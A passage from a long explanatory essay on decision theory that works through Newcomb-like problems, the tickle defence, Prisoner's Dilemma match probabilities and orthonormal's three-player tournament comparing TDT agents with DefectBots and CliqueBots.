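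This problem fails the bypass test because the utility function affects the box directly. Neither output changes the probability that the box is full, so taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one. A TDT agent therefore takes both boxes here, for the reason a CDT agent gives in the ordinary problem.

To fill in the dependence term, then, one has to know how the Predictor makes its forecasts as well as how accurate they are. A Predictor may consider someone's desires when working out what they will choose. If it follows the person's reasoning through to the end, this isn't a bypass, because a different output would have led to a different forecast. If it relies on a rule of thumb that greedy people take both boxes, it will make the same forecast for a greedy person whatever that person decides.

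Yudkowsky and Soares describe a medical problem with the same arithmetic. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the disease. In this imaginary world, smoking itself is harmless and worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. If the agent escapes cancer with probability q, refraining is worth 1,000,000 × q and smoking is worth 1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares say a predictor differs from a lesion because it has a model of the agent and reasons about what the agent will do.

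### Predictors that punish

Yudkowsky also imagines a Predictor that penalizes a decision theory he calls Q. It examines an agent named Quenya at seven in the morning and leaves the closed box empty if she follows Q. For anyone who doesn't follow Q, it puts the million in the box. No choice affects the contents, so everybody should take both boxes, and Quenya's bad luck doesn't count against Q. The problem isn't decision-determined, because the Predictor responds to her theory. It can still pass the bypass test, because if the Predictor checks only which theory she follows and ignores what she wants, all followers of Q can use the same table.

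A Predictor that punishes a utility function is a different matter. Suppose it plays the usual game, with 99% accuracy, against people who want the money for charity, but always leaves the box empty for people who want it for themselves. Take one person of each kind, both of whom value every dollar equally:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money for charity | 990,000 | 11,000 |
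| Wants money for themselves | 0 | 1,000 |

The charitable person should take one box and the selfish person should take both. They give each sum of money the same utility, so they differ only in the dependence term, which no one can specify without knowing what the money is for.

The Predictor needn't be hostile for this to happen. It might predict charitable people's choices with 99% accuracy but do no better than chance with selfish people. For a selfish person, the expected value of taking one box would then be 500,000 and of taking both 501,000, so the best choices would be the same as before.

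### The chewing-gum problem

Philosophers often call the chewing-gum problem Solomon's problem, after an older version about King Solomon. If g is the probability that the agent has the gene, Yudkowsky's death rates for carriers and non-carriers give these overall risks of a fatal throat abscess:

Chewing: 0.89 × g + 0.08 × (1 − g) = 0.08 + 0.81 × g

Not chewing: 0.99 × g + 0.11 × (1 − g) = 0.11 + 0.88 × g

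Chewing lowers the risk by 0.03 + 0.07 × g, which is 3 percentage points for someone who certainly lacks the gene and 10 for someone who certainly has it. It is safer at every value of g. (An agent who hated gum enough might still refuse it, but that would be a matter of utilities.)

The utility function does change the probabilities here, because the gene causes both the craving and the abscesses. To put numbers on this, suppose that 95% of people who crave gum carry the gene, and 5% of everyone else. The risks of death are then roughly:

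| | Chew | Don't chew |
|---|---|---|
| Craves gum | 85% | 95% |
| Doesn't crave gum | 12% | 15% |

The craving greatly affects the agent's prospects but doesn't change what it should do. An agent that applies EDT without taking its own craving into account wrongly compares chewers in general with non-chewers in general. Most chewers crave gum and most non-chewers don't, so the agent is roughly comparing the 85% in one corner of the table with the 15% in the opposite corner, but no single person can choose between those two.

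Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, makes the same point with algebra, using a parasite that may make people fond of cats and may also make them ill. Let s be the small pleasure of adoring cats and B the large harm from the illness. An agent following EDT adores cats only if s ÷ B is greater than the difference in the rate of illness between people who adore cats and people who don't. After surgery on the causal graph, the probability of illness is the same for both choices, so adoring cats is better by exactly s. The agent's choice shouldn't depend on the strength of the correlation, as it does under EDT.

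### The tickle defence

The tickle defence of EDT is that an agent can notice its own craving (the "tickle"). An agent that knows it craves gum knows which row of the table it is in, so deciding to chew brings no further bad news. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people both like grapes and burst into flames, so someone who already wants grapes may as well eat them.

This works only if agents can tell what they want. For those who can't, Eells proposed treating a tentative decision as evidence, reconsidering in light of it, and repeating this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky points out that the decision may never settle.

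Eells's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on the same idea. According to *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), Eells assumed that the prediction and the choice have a hidden common cause, which affects the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that is aware of its beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, and may as well take the extra thousand.

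TDT accepts this reasoning for gum but not for the Predictor. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* treats the tickle as part of the starting state that the agent holds fixed. Once the agent knows that state, its choice gives it no further evidence about the gene. But it still doesn't know what the computation will output, just as someone can inspect two calculators without learning the answer to a multiplication they haven't finished. The choice and the forecast therefore remain connected even after the agent has examined itself completely.

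Nozick had asked people who favour taking one box to say how Newcomb's problem differs from problems like the one about gum, and this is TDT's answer. Yudkowsky also offers evidence of a difference that doesn't depend on TDT. If an agent following CDT could bind itself before the Predictor arrived, it would bind itself to take one box, because doing so would cause the Predictor to fill that box. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum.

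The correlation between chewing gum and the gene can also disappear. If everyone who read the medical research followed CDT, they would all chew gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene among them. To keep the correlation, Yudkowsky supposes that the gene determines which decision theory people follow, so that carriers reason their way to chewing gum and other people reason their way to avoiding it. A carrier who considers the output "avoid gum" must then assume that all the other carriers avoid it too. In that case, avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good health, and more carriers would die.

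Spohn, who had long favoured taking both boxes, now argues that even a causal decision theorist should take only one. In his graph, the agent's whole decision situation, which includes its desires as well as its intention, causes both the prediction and the act. He thinks the same structure appears in a variant of the smoking problem where the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. He concludes that a rational person in that variant would neither smoke nor want to.

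The bypass test separates these two cases. The desire to smoke is connected to the cancer by a path that bypasses the decision, so the risk is the same whether or not the person smokes, and someone who has the desire and follows TDT would smoke. Spohn's advice seems right only if people can choose their desires along with their acts, whereas TDT takes the desires as given.

### Three grades of dependence on the utility function

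We can sort these problems into three grades by how much the utility function matters to the dependence term:

| Grade | What the utility function does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves every probability the same | Newcomb's problem; the Predictor that hates theory Q |
| 2 | Changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the acts | The Predictor that measures the desire for money; chewing gum |
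| 3 | Changes what each act leads to, so that a different act may be best | The Predictor that punishes selfish people |

At grade 1, one person could write down the utilities and another the probabilities without consulting each other. At grade 2, the second person needs to know what the agent wants to say how likely the agent is to get rich or fall ill, but could recommend an act without knowing this. At grade 3, the second person also needs to know what the agent wants before recommending an act.

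A problem belongs to grade 2 only if the acts rank the same at every probability of the background condition. If gum protected carriers but harmed everyone else, people who craved it should chew and people who didn't should abstain. The craving would still be only evidence, but it would change what the agent should expect from each act, so the problem would belong to grade 3.

A single-agent problem needs a rather contrived Predictor or an unusual gene to be grade 3, but a second player who chooses by working out what the agent wants could produce a grade 3 problem without contrivance.

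## Two players: when their choices can be treated as one computation

In 2011, a LessWrong contributor called orthonormal posted a puzzle about TDT and a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the comments, orthonormal said that Yudkowsky's description of the theory seems to keep the utility function separate from the causal graph, but then retracted the claim for games with more than one player. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor responds only to the agent's choice, so the agent's utilities are used only at the end, when it evaluates the outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, another player has to work out what the agent will do, which depends on what the agent wants.

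Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that agents following TDT can't expect to choose alike just because they have equivalent places in the game. Swapping the agents in the game and in their utility functions at the same time must also leave the game unchanged.

### One payoff table, three causal graphs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the utilities used earlier, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. These numbers alone don't determine what a player should do, because they don't show how the two choices are related.

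If both players run the same computation, the causal graph has one logical node with an arrow to each player's choice. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which is worth 5 to each of them, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which is worth 1 to each. An agent following TDT therefore cooperates.

This calculation never uses the 6 or the 0. Yudkowsky argues that an agent should not consider a world in which one computation has two different outputs, just as it should not consider one in which 678 × 987 has one answer on Earth and another on Neptune. Any agent that deliberates has to imagine some impossible worlds, because its computation will have only one output, but it doesn't know which worlds are impossible until it finishes. An agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself, however, can rule out from the start any world in which the two choose differently.

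If the choices are independent instead, the graph has a node for each player and no link between them. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 5q and defecting is worth 6q + 1 × (1 − q) = 5q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so a TDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

Many cases lie somewhere between these two. Let r be the match probability, which is the probability that the other player's choice equals the agent's own, whichever the agent chooses. The expected utilities are:

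Cooperate: 5 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 5r

Defect: 1 × r + 6 × (1 − r) = 6 − 5r

| Match probability r | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |

The agent should cooperate if r is above 0.6. For other payoffs, let T be the utility of defecting alone, R of mutual cooperation, P of mutual defection and S of cooperating alone. Cooperating is then better when:

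r > (T − S) ÷ ((T − S) + (R − P))

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Newcomb's problem can take the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and receives a million if the other player leaves theirs. The threshold for r is then 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5005, the same accuracy the Predictor needed to make taking one box worthwhile. But the Predictor's accuracy is given in the problem, whereas r describes another player who is doing their own calculation.

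### Where a match probability comes from

An agent may not know whether the other player runs the same computation. Yudkowsky represents this doubt with an extra variable that works like a switch between computations. Let w be the probability that the other player runs the agent's own computation, and suppose that otherwise the two choices are independent. By cooperating instead of defecting, the agent gains 4 if the computations are the same (5 instead of 1) and loses 1 if they aren't. The agent should therefore cooperate if 4w is greater than 1 − w, or equivalently if w is above 0.2.

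The threshold of a one-in-five chance of facing a copy agrees with the earlier threshold, because if players who aren't copies toss a coin, the match probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If they always defect instead, the threshold for w is still 0.2, but there is no single match probability, because the other player matches a cooperating agent only 20% of the time and a defecting agent every time.

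Past results are a poor guide to either number. Suppose people play this game only against their siblings. Half the families raise their children to cooperate, and these children do so 90% of the time, while children from the other families cooperate 10% of the time. Apart from their shared upbringing, siblings choose independently. They match in 82% of games (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Using 0.82 for r gives 4.1 for cooperating and 1.9 for defecting, but this repeats the mistake of refusing the gum. People from cooperative families have siblings who will cooperate 90% of the time whatever they choose themselves, so for them cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 5.5.

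The philosopher William MacAskill uses a similar correlation in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) to criticize TDT's successor. He imagines a Predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An agent following functional decision theory would apparently treat this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the Predictor made its forecast.

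Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied that the correlation might partly come from shared reasoning. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they approach the problem. If a Scot who had read it chose differently, the other readers might too, though this link could be too weak to change the forecast. Likewise, a shared fairy tale that gave a w of 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not make cooperating worthwhile.

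### Humans and a paperclip maximizer

Two players can run the same computation even if neither cares what the other wants. In a 2008 post, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky complains that the usual story asks people to pretend they are selfish. Most people feel some sympathy for the other prisoner, so they don't prefer defecting alone to mutual cooperation. So he replaces the other prisoner with a machine from another dimension that feels neither pleasure nor pain and wants only to increase the number of paperclips in its own universe.

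Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. Humans can make this substance only by working with the machine, which can use it to produce paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the supply. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
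| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Most readers would surely rather save a third billion people than let the machine have two paperclips. Yet if both sides reason this way and defect, one billion fewer people survive than if both had cooperated, and two billion fewer than if only the machine had. The post leaves the decision to the reader.

Suppose that both sides follow TDT, and that each values every additional billion lives, or every additional paperclip, as much as the last. They run the same algorithm with different parameters. Replacing "lives" and "paperclips" with "what I want" gives both sides the same inputs, as replacing names with "I" did for Mary and Norman. If everything else they know also matches, the graph has one logical node. Each side then compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. If the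 match is less than certain, each needs r above 0.75 to cooperate, because the gain from mutual cooperation is now smaller relative to the other payoffs.

### Nesov's condition

The paperclip game shows why Nesov asks for two swaps. Suppose the humans and the machine change places in the table, so that each controls the choice that used to belong to the other, but the humans still want lives and the machine still wants paperclips. If the humans cooperate, two billion more people live, whatever the machine does. The machine likewise gets two more paperclips by cooperating. Both would cooperate without any special theory, so there would be no dilemma. Swapping what they want as well restores the original game, with the names exchanged.

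Both players must have the same utility u(x, y) for each of the four combinations of choices, where x is the player's own choice and y is the other player's. Each player then has the same problem from their own point of view.

This is slightly stricter than necessary, because the units of utility are arbitrary. It is enough that multiplying one player's utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant gives the other player's utilities. One player's payoffs in billions of lives can therefore correspond to the other's in single paperclips, and nobody has to say how many paperclips a life is worth.

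It isn't enough for both players to rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose the humans care most about saving the first billion people, so that saving none, one, two and three billion has utilities of 0, 2, 2.5 and 3. They still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no rescaling can make their utility function match the machine's. Their threshold is now 3 ÷ (3 + 0.5), or about 0.86, while the machine's is 0.75.

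Wanting the same outcome isn't enough either. If Mary and Norman both want Mary to have the money, they fail Nesov's condition, because swapping their names produces a different game, in which both want Norman to have it. Two rivals who each want the money for themselves can satisfy the condition.

### Hofstadter's superrationality

The conclusion for cases that meet this condition predates TDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in a symmetric game who reason equally well will reach the same answer, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice, and choose the best. He called this superrationality. Nesov thought TDT added little to it in the symmetric case. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because an actual algorithm to which Hofstadter's argument applied would be a great advance.

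In the abstract of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky promises to review the Prisoner's Dilemma and show that TDT formalizes superrationality. But the table of contents lists no section on the game, and the section on the decision procedure uses Newcomb's problem as its example and postpones the formal algorithm. The passage about Mary and Norman, in the discussion of chewing gum, is the useful part for a two-player analysis. It explains what Hofstadter's players would have in common, namely a single abstract computation.

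### When the payoffs differ

To see what happens when Nesov's condition fails, suppose Mary and Norman both follow TDT and play the original game. Norman's utilities stay as they were, but mutual cooperation is now worth only 2 to Mary instead of 5. She still ranks the four outcomes in the same order, so she still faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Her threshold rises:

| Mary's utility for mutual cooperation | Match probability above which she cooperates |
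|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 |

Suppose someone tells Norman and Mary that their match probability is 0.7. Norman calculates an expected payoff of 3.5 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, so he cooperates. Mary calculates 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, so she defects. Norman gets 0 and Mary gets 6. Players who follow these calculations will never match, so the 0.7 they started from was wrong.

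The same thing happens for any r between 0.6 and about 0.86. No one can tell these values are wrong without knowing both players' utilities. In Newcomb's problem, changing the agent's utility function could change how accurate the Predictor had to be, but not how accurate it was. Here, lowering one of Mary's utilities changes both her threshold and the probability she should compare with it.

The bypass test gives the same result. Norman compares Mary's utilities with his own to decide whether he can treat her choice as a copy of his. This connects her utility function to his choice by a route that bypasses the output of her computation, so the problem lacks full separation. It still has formal separation, but Mary can't use that to fill in the utilities and the probabilities independently.

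Comparing the players' choices doesn't show which other values of r are right. If both assume 0.3, both defect, and if both assume 0.9, both cooperate, so their choices match either way. But r also describes what the other player would have done if the agent had chosen differently, which the result of the game doesn't reveal. Two players who always defect will match every time, even if their choices are independent.

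A small difference in utilities may not prevent cooperation. If r is 0.7, Mary will cooperate as long as mutual cooperation is worth more than about 3.57 to her. But players with different utilities need some reason other than symmetry to believe that r is 0.7, and a theory of what they should do is partly a theory of bargaining.

### The fallacy of the twins

Some critics reject the argument even for exact copies. The economist Ken Binmore calls it the "fallacy of the twins", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1994 book for an extended rebuttal. He accepts that two rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, but he holds that this conclusion must be whatever is rational for each of them separately. So a player who considers cooperating isn't justified in assuming that the other would cooperate too. If one player's choice determined the other's,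 there would be only one decision, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Levinstein and Soares give functional decision theory's reply in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Two implementations of the same mathematical function give the same result for logical reasons, not because one causes the other. You are free to choose the output of your own algorithm, and your twin runs the same algorithm. They therefore conclude that the correlation between your choice and your twin's isn't spurious, and that you should take it into account.

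Yudkowsky also argues from consistency. He imagines a CDT agent that watches a thousand people play Newcomb's problem. Whenever a player takes only the closed box, the agent correctly infers that the box is full. When its own turn comes, it switches to a graph in which its choice and the box's contents are unrelated. Yudkowsky asks why the agent should treat itself as a special case. One could ask the same of someone who always infers one twin's choice from the other's when watching twins play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but treats the choices as independent when playing against their own twin.

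Binmore is right that knowing both players are rational isn't enough to treat their choices as one computation, because they might reason in different ways, and then there is no shared node. His point about what to call the game matters less. If the players' choices must be independent for a game to count as a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent following TDT will defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate with its copy in a different game with the same payoffs.

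This leaves a disagreement about what would have happened if an agent's computation had produced a different output. Claims of this kind are counterpossibles, which are claims about what would follow from something impossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that functional decision theory needs an account of them and that its proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. It seems natural to suppose that the outputs of exact copies would change together, but it is much harder to say what else would change if the other player were only similar.

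(Experiments with real twins don't help much here. They cooperate more often than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy knows of no suggestion that they do so because of this argument.)

### What makes two computations the same?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two players run the same computation. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The foreign calculator may compute each answer and then negate it, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or people in that country may use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case it runs the same algorithm and only the notation differs.

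MacAskill thinks nothing in the machine determines which description is right. If so, nothing in a Predictor determines whether it ran the agent's algorithm, and functional decision theory recommends one box or two depending on how somebody chooses to interpret the Predictor's symbols. The same would be true of the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent arguably doesn't need to decide between the two descriptions of the calculator. Anyone who sees 669186 on the ordinary calculator can tell that the foreign one will show −669186, whatever the minus sign means. Yudkowsky allows two computations to share a node if each possible output of one implies the corresponding output of the other, even if one takes a shortcut. Two players could therefore share a node even if one writes "1" for cooperating and the other writes "0", as long as each knows how to translate.

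MacAskill expects this reply. He thinks any account of when one process depends on another will have the same problem, because a sufficiently creative translation can make almost any physical process count as running almost any computation. Some part of the American economy might happen to correspond, step by step, to an agent's decision algorithm. Imagining a different decision would then mean imagining a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice.

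Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence. Requiring the translation to be available before anyone knows the results might help. The owner of the foreign calculator can state the rule about minus signs before pressing a key, and use it to predict what the display will show. Someone who matches the economy to a decision after observing both can't use the translation to predict anything. This requirement excludes the economy, but it doesn't define when two computations are the same.

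Demski also points out that many people already regard probabilities as subjective, so a decision theory can work even if some of the numbers it uses have no objective basis. He concedes that less indeterminacy is still better. He also thinks that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computation a physical process is running. This argument will persuade only people who think that minds are computations.

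MacAskill raises a related objection about sharp boundaries. He imagines a simple physical process that becomes more like a Predictor by tiny steps. At some step, functional decision theory must switch from taking both boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter. A similar switch would occur if someone altered the program of an agent's copy one line at a time until the agent should no longer cooperate with it.

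Demski answers that every theory based on expected utility has such switches, since a tiny change can always make the second-best option the best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that grows less sure it is facing a copy will switch to defecting when w falls to 0.2. Cooperating and defecting have the same expected utility there, so an agent that switches slightly too early or too late loses very little. This is a good answer if the agent is merely uncertain whether the computations are the same, but it is less convincing if, as MacAskill believes, there is no fact about whether they are.

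### How could the players find out?

Even with a good definition, the players would have to establish that it applied to them. In 2011, Nesov doubted that anyone had specified TDT well enough to guarantee that two agents following it would cooperate. He asked what it means for two such agents to have equivalent algorithms, and how they would find out that they do.

Equal utilities aren't enough to make two players' choices one computation, because the computation's inputs also include what each player believes. Suppose Mary and Norman have the original utilities again, and both follow TDT. Norman thinks there is a 90% chance that Mary runs the same computation as he does, so he cooperates. Mary thinks the chance is only 10%, so she defects. Because their beliefs differ, they aren't running the same computation, which makes Mary's doubt self-fulfilling. Norman gets nothing because he cooperated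 while she defected.

If both players think there is a 10% chance that they are running the same computation, and all their other inputs match, then they are in fact running the same one. But neither is confident enough to act on it, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 5. To cooperate, they need to run the same computation and have good evidence that they do.

In orthonormal's puzzle, the players have such evidence because they receive each other's source code. The game is also symmetric, so Nesov accepted that his doubts didn't affect it. One commenter argued that players who can read each other's code don't even need to be alike, as long as each sees that the other will cooperate if it finds that its cooperation would be returned.

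## Cooperation from values and cooperation from dependence, tested with three players

An agent can start cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma if either part of the formula changes. It may start to care what the other player gets, which changes its utilities, or it may come to believe that the other player runs the same computation, which changes its dependence term. An onlooker might not notice the difference between these two changes until the agent plays against someone who always defects.

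### Caring about a stranger, or facing a twin

We can treat the numbers in the two-player table as thousands of dollars for each player, not as utilities, to leave room for the players' feelings. Each player either takes $1,000 or has $5,000 go to the other player. A player who defects against a cooperator gets both amounts, $6,000 in total.

Suppose a CDT agent values a dollar for the other player at a fraction *a* of a dollar for itself. Cooperating costs it one dollar and gives the other player five, so it cooperates if 5*a* > 1, that is, if *a* > 0.2. It doesn't have to predict what the other player will do.

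A selfish TDT agent puts no value on the other player's 5, but it cooperates with its twin because setting their shared output to "cooperate" makes the twin send 5 back. If the chance of facing a twin is w, the agent gives up 1 for an expected 5w, so the threshold is again 0.2. Here w is the probability of facing a twin, whereas in the earlier case it was the weight the agent put on the other player's payoff. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses payoffs of 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, and 10 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator when only one player defects. Cooperating then lowers the player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, so both thresholds are 0.5.

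The agents part ways when they meet fixed strategies. DefectBot always defects, and CooperateBot always cooperates.

| | Against its twin | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish CDT agent | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| CDT agent with a = 0.5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Selfish TDT agent | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Against DefectBot, the caring agent cooperates. It gets nothing, but DefectBot gets 6, which the agent values at 3. Defecting would be worth only 1.5 to it (1 for itself and half of DefectBot's 1). The selfish TDT agent defects because it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Topper reaches the same result for functional decision theory, whose followers stop cooperating when the other player doesn't share their decision function.

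The two motives can also add up. Suppose a TDT agent gives the other player's money a weight of 0.15 and thinks there is a 10% chance of facing its twin. Neither motive alone is enough to make it cooperate, but together the expected 0.5 it gets back and the 0.735 it gains from the other player's better result outweigh the cost of 1. Its cooperation therefore can't be attributed to just one part of the formula.

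### Could different desires do the work?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that the right desires could provide most of the benefits of functional decision theory. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, and in 2018 he published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. The post describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each spends 1 year in prison, and if both confess, each spends 5. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years.

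Schwarz holds that a selfish Twinky should confess, and he calls the opposite advice insane. He grants that people who stay silent do better here, and that similar situations were arguably common in human evolution. But evolution could have produced people who stay silent without giving them a new decision theory. He points out that if Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence would become her dominant option, meaning the better one whatever the clone did.

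This is very nearly right. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence cuts their combined sentences from 10 years to 2. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years whatever Twinky does, so silence and confessing are equally good. If Twinky gave the clone's sentence a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, she would need to be about 42% confident of the clone's silence before staying silent herself. Unlike in the dollar game, what Twinky gives up by cooperating depends on the other player (1 year if the clone is silent and 5 if the clone confesses), so she still has some need to predict the clone even if she cares about her.

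Schwarz's other example is blackmail. Donald would rather pay Stormy than have his secret come out, and Stormy knows this. Under functional decision theory, Donald should refuse, so a blackmailer who can foresee his refusal has a reason to leave him alone. A CDT agent too proud to give in would be just as safe. Schwarz says if he had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

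He accepts that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise. Concern for others doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, since the Predictor has no stake in the money. A designer could instead make the agent dislike taking the open box more than it values the $1,000 inside. The agent would then take only the other box, and a good Predictor would have put the million there. This would work, but it seems a strange preference to have.

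A LessWrong post, *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, replies that the utility function is part of each problem, so changing it produces a new problem. For comparison, the chess computer Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The post also objects that the changes are ad hoc, because Twinky needs sympathy while Donald needs pride.

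The reply is right about the Twinky in the story, who doesn't care about her clone and can't solve her problem by becoming someone else. But Schwarz was answering a question about evolution and design, and a designer can choose an agent's desires as freely as its decision theory. The complaint about ad hoc changes is fair, although people do seem to have both sympathy and pride.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as doing well. Schwarz says that once the blackmailer's demand has arrived, the person who pays does better. Over a lifetime, the person who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer demands. A commenter on the reply quoted Caspar Oesterheld's view that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, and that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory. The post's author answered that the utilities are a clear measure in the twin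 game.

In one of Schwarz's cases, someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had advised against having children, this person might never have existed, and they prefer a miserable life to none. So they follow the theory, have children and are miserable, while someone who follows CDT stays childless and happy.

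According to the reply, the comparison unfairly gives the CDT agent a luckier father. If each father had followed his own child's theory, the CDT agent would probably not have been born. Comparing the theories therefore requires deciding whether to count people who are never born and so never face the choice. The three-player tournament raises a similar question because it also uses the number of children as its score.

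### The tournament

orthonormal's 2011 post, *Decision Theory Paradox*, describes a population of agents and a powerful being called Omega. In each round, Omega draws three agents at random, wipes their memories, shows them one another's source code and privately asks each to cooperate or defect. An agent that defects gets 2 children. An agent that cooperates gets none from its own choice, but each of the other two players gets 3. The children have the same decision theory as their parent and join the population, while the three players leave it.

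If all three cooperate, each has 6 children, and if all three defect, each has 2. Defecting always adds 2 to a player's own total, so CDT agents defect every time and behave like DefectBots. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible and doesn't care about anyone else's, even its relatives'. orthonormal added this condition so that no agent would cooperate to help its relatives, which leaves the dependence term as the only possible reason to cooperate.

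The TDT agents in a group all face the same problem, and each wants the same thing for itself, so their choices share a logical node. Setting it gives each of them this many children:

| The other two players | "Cooperate" | "Defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Two TDT agents | 6 | 2 |
| One TDT agent and one DefectBot | 3 | 2 |
| Two DefectBots | 0 | 2 |

A TDT agent therefore cooperates whenever at least one of the other players is also a TDT agent. If the other two players are a TDT agent and a DefectBot, it gives up 2 children and receives 3 from the other TDT agent. But the DefectBot receives 3 from each TDT agent and keeps its own 2, for a total of 8, which is more than a TDT agent can get in any group.

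### Why the population settles at half and half

Let p be the share of TDT agents in a large population where everyone else is a DefectBot. An agent's two companions are both TDT agents with probability p², one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and both DefectBots with probability (1 − p)². The average numbers of children are:

TDT agent: 6p² + 3 × 2p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 2p + 2p²

DefectBot: 8p² + 2(1 − p²) = 2 + 6p²

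A DefectBot gets 8 only when both other players are TDT agents. If only one of them is, that agent sees two DefectBots and defects, so all three players get 2.

On average, a TDT agent has 2p(1 − 2p) more children than a DefectBot. This difference is positive if p is below one half and negative if p is above it, so the population moves towards equal numbers of the two kinds from either side. At one half, both kinds average 3.5 children. In a population of only TDT agents, each would have 6.

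*Decision Theory Paradox Answer Key*, by orthonormal, models a large population with a differential equation and finds the same equilibrium, though orthonormal admits that this isn't a rigorous proof. The rarer kind's share grows because it has more children per agent, even though the more numerous kind may have more in total.

In the original post, orthonormal says that the TDT agents' rate of reproduction falls to less than 30% of what it would be without DefectBots. This fits the solutions' count of children per round, which averages 5.25 TDT children in the mixed population and 18 in a population of TDT agents alone, a fall to about 29%. But only half of the agents that Omega draws from the mixed population are TDT agents, so the figure fits a count of TDT children per head of the whole population, 1.75 against 6. An individual TDT agent's average falls only from 6 children to 3.5, or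 58% of what it would be without DefectBots.

### One extra child

orthonormal then raises the payoffs, so that defecting gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the other players 201. Mutual cooperation now brings 402 children each, about twice as many as mutual defection. The TDT agents follow the same rule as before, because 201 is still more than 200. The averages become:

TDT agent: 200 + 2p + 200p²

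DefectBot: 200 + 402p²

These are equal when p is 1/101, so the population settles with 100 DefectBots for every TDT agent. More generally, if defecting gives d children and cooperating gives each of the others c, with c greater than d, the TDT agents' share settles at:

p = 2(c − d) ÷ (2c − d)

When two TDT agents cooperate beside a DefectBot, each has one more child than it would have had by defecting, and the DefectBot has 402 more.

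If c is lowered from 201 to 199, a TDT agent grouped with another TDT agent and a DefectBot would get 199 children by cooperating and 200 by defecting, so it defects. Three TDT agents still cooperate, and each gets 398 children. DefectBots never get more than 200, while TDT agents average 200 + 198p², so the TDT agents take over. Making cooperation slightly less productive turns their near-total defeat into a victory. Their decision theory and utility function are the same in both versions, so it is hard to see how a defect in their reasoning could explain the difference.

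### CliqueBots

CliqueBot is a simple strategy that cooperates only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. No choice by a TDT agent can change that, so a TDT agent treats a CliqueBot as it would a DefectBot. Let y be the share of TDT agents and z the share of CliqueBots, with DefectBots making up the rest. The formulas in the answer key simplify to these average numbers of children:

DefectBot: 2 + 6y²

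TDT agent: 2 + 2y + 2y²

CliqueBot: 2 + 6y² + 4z²

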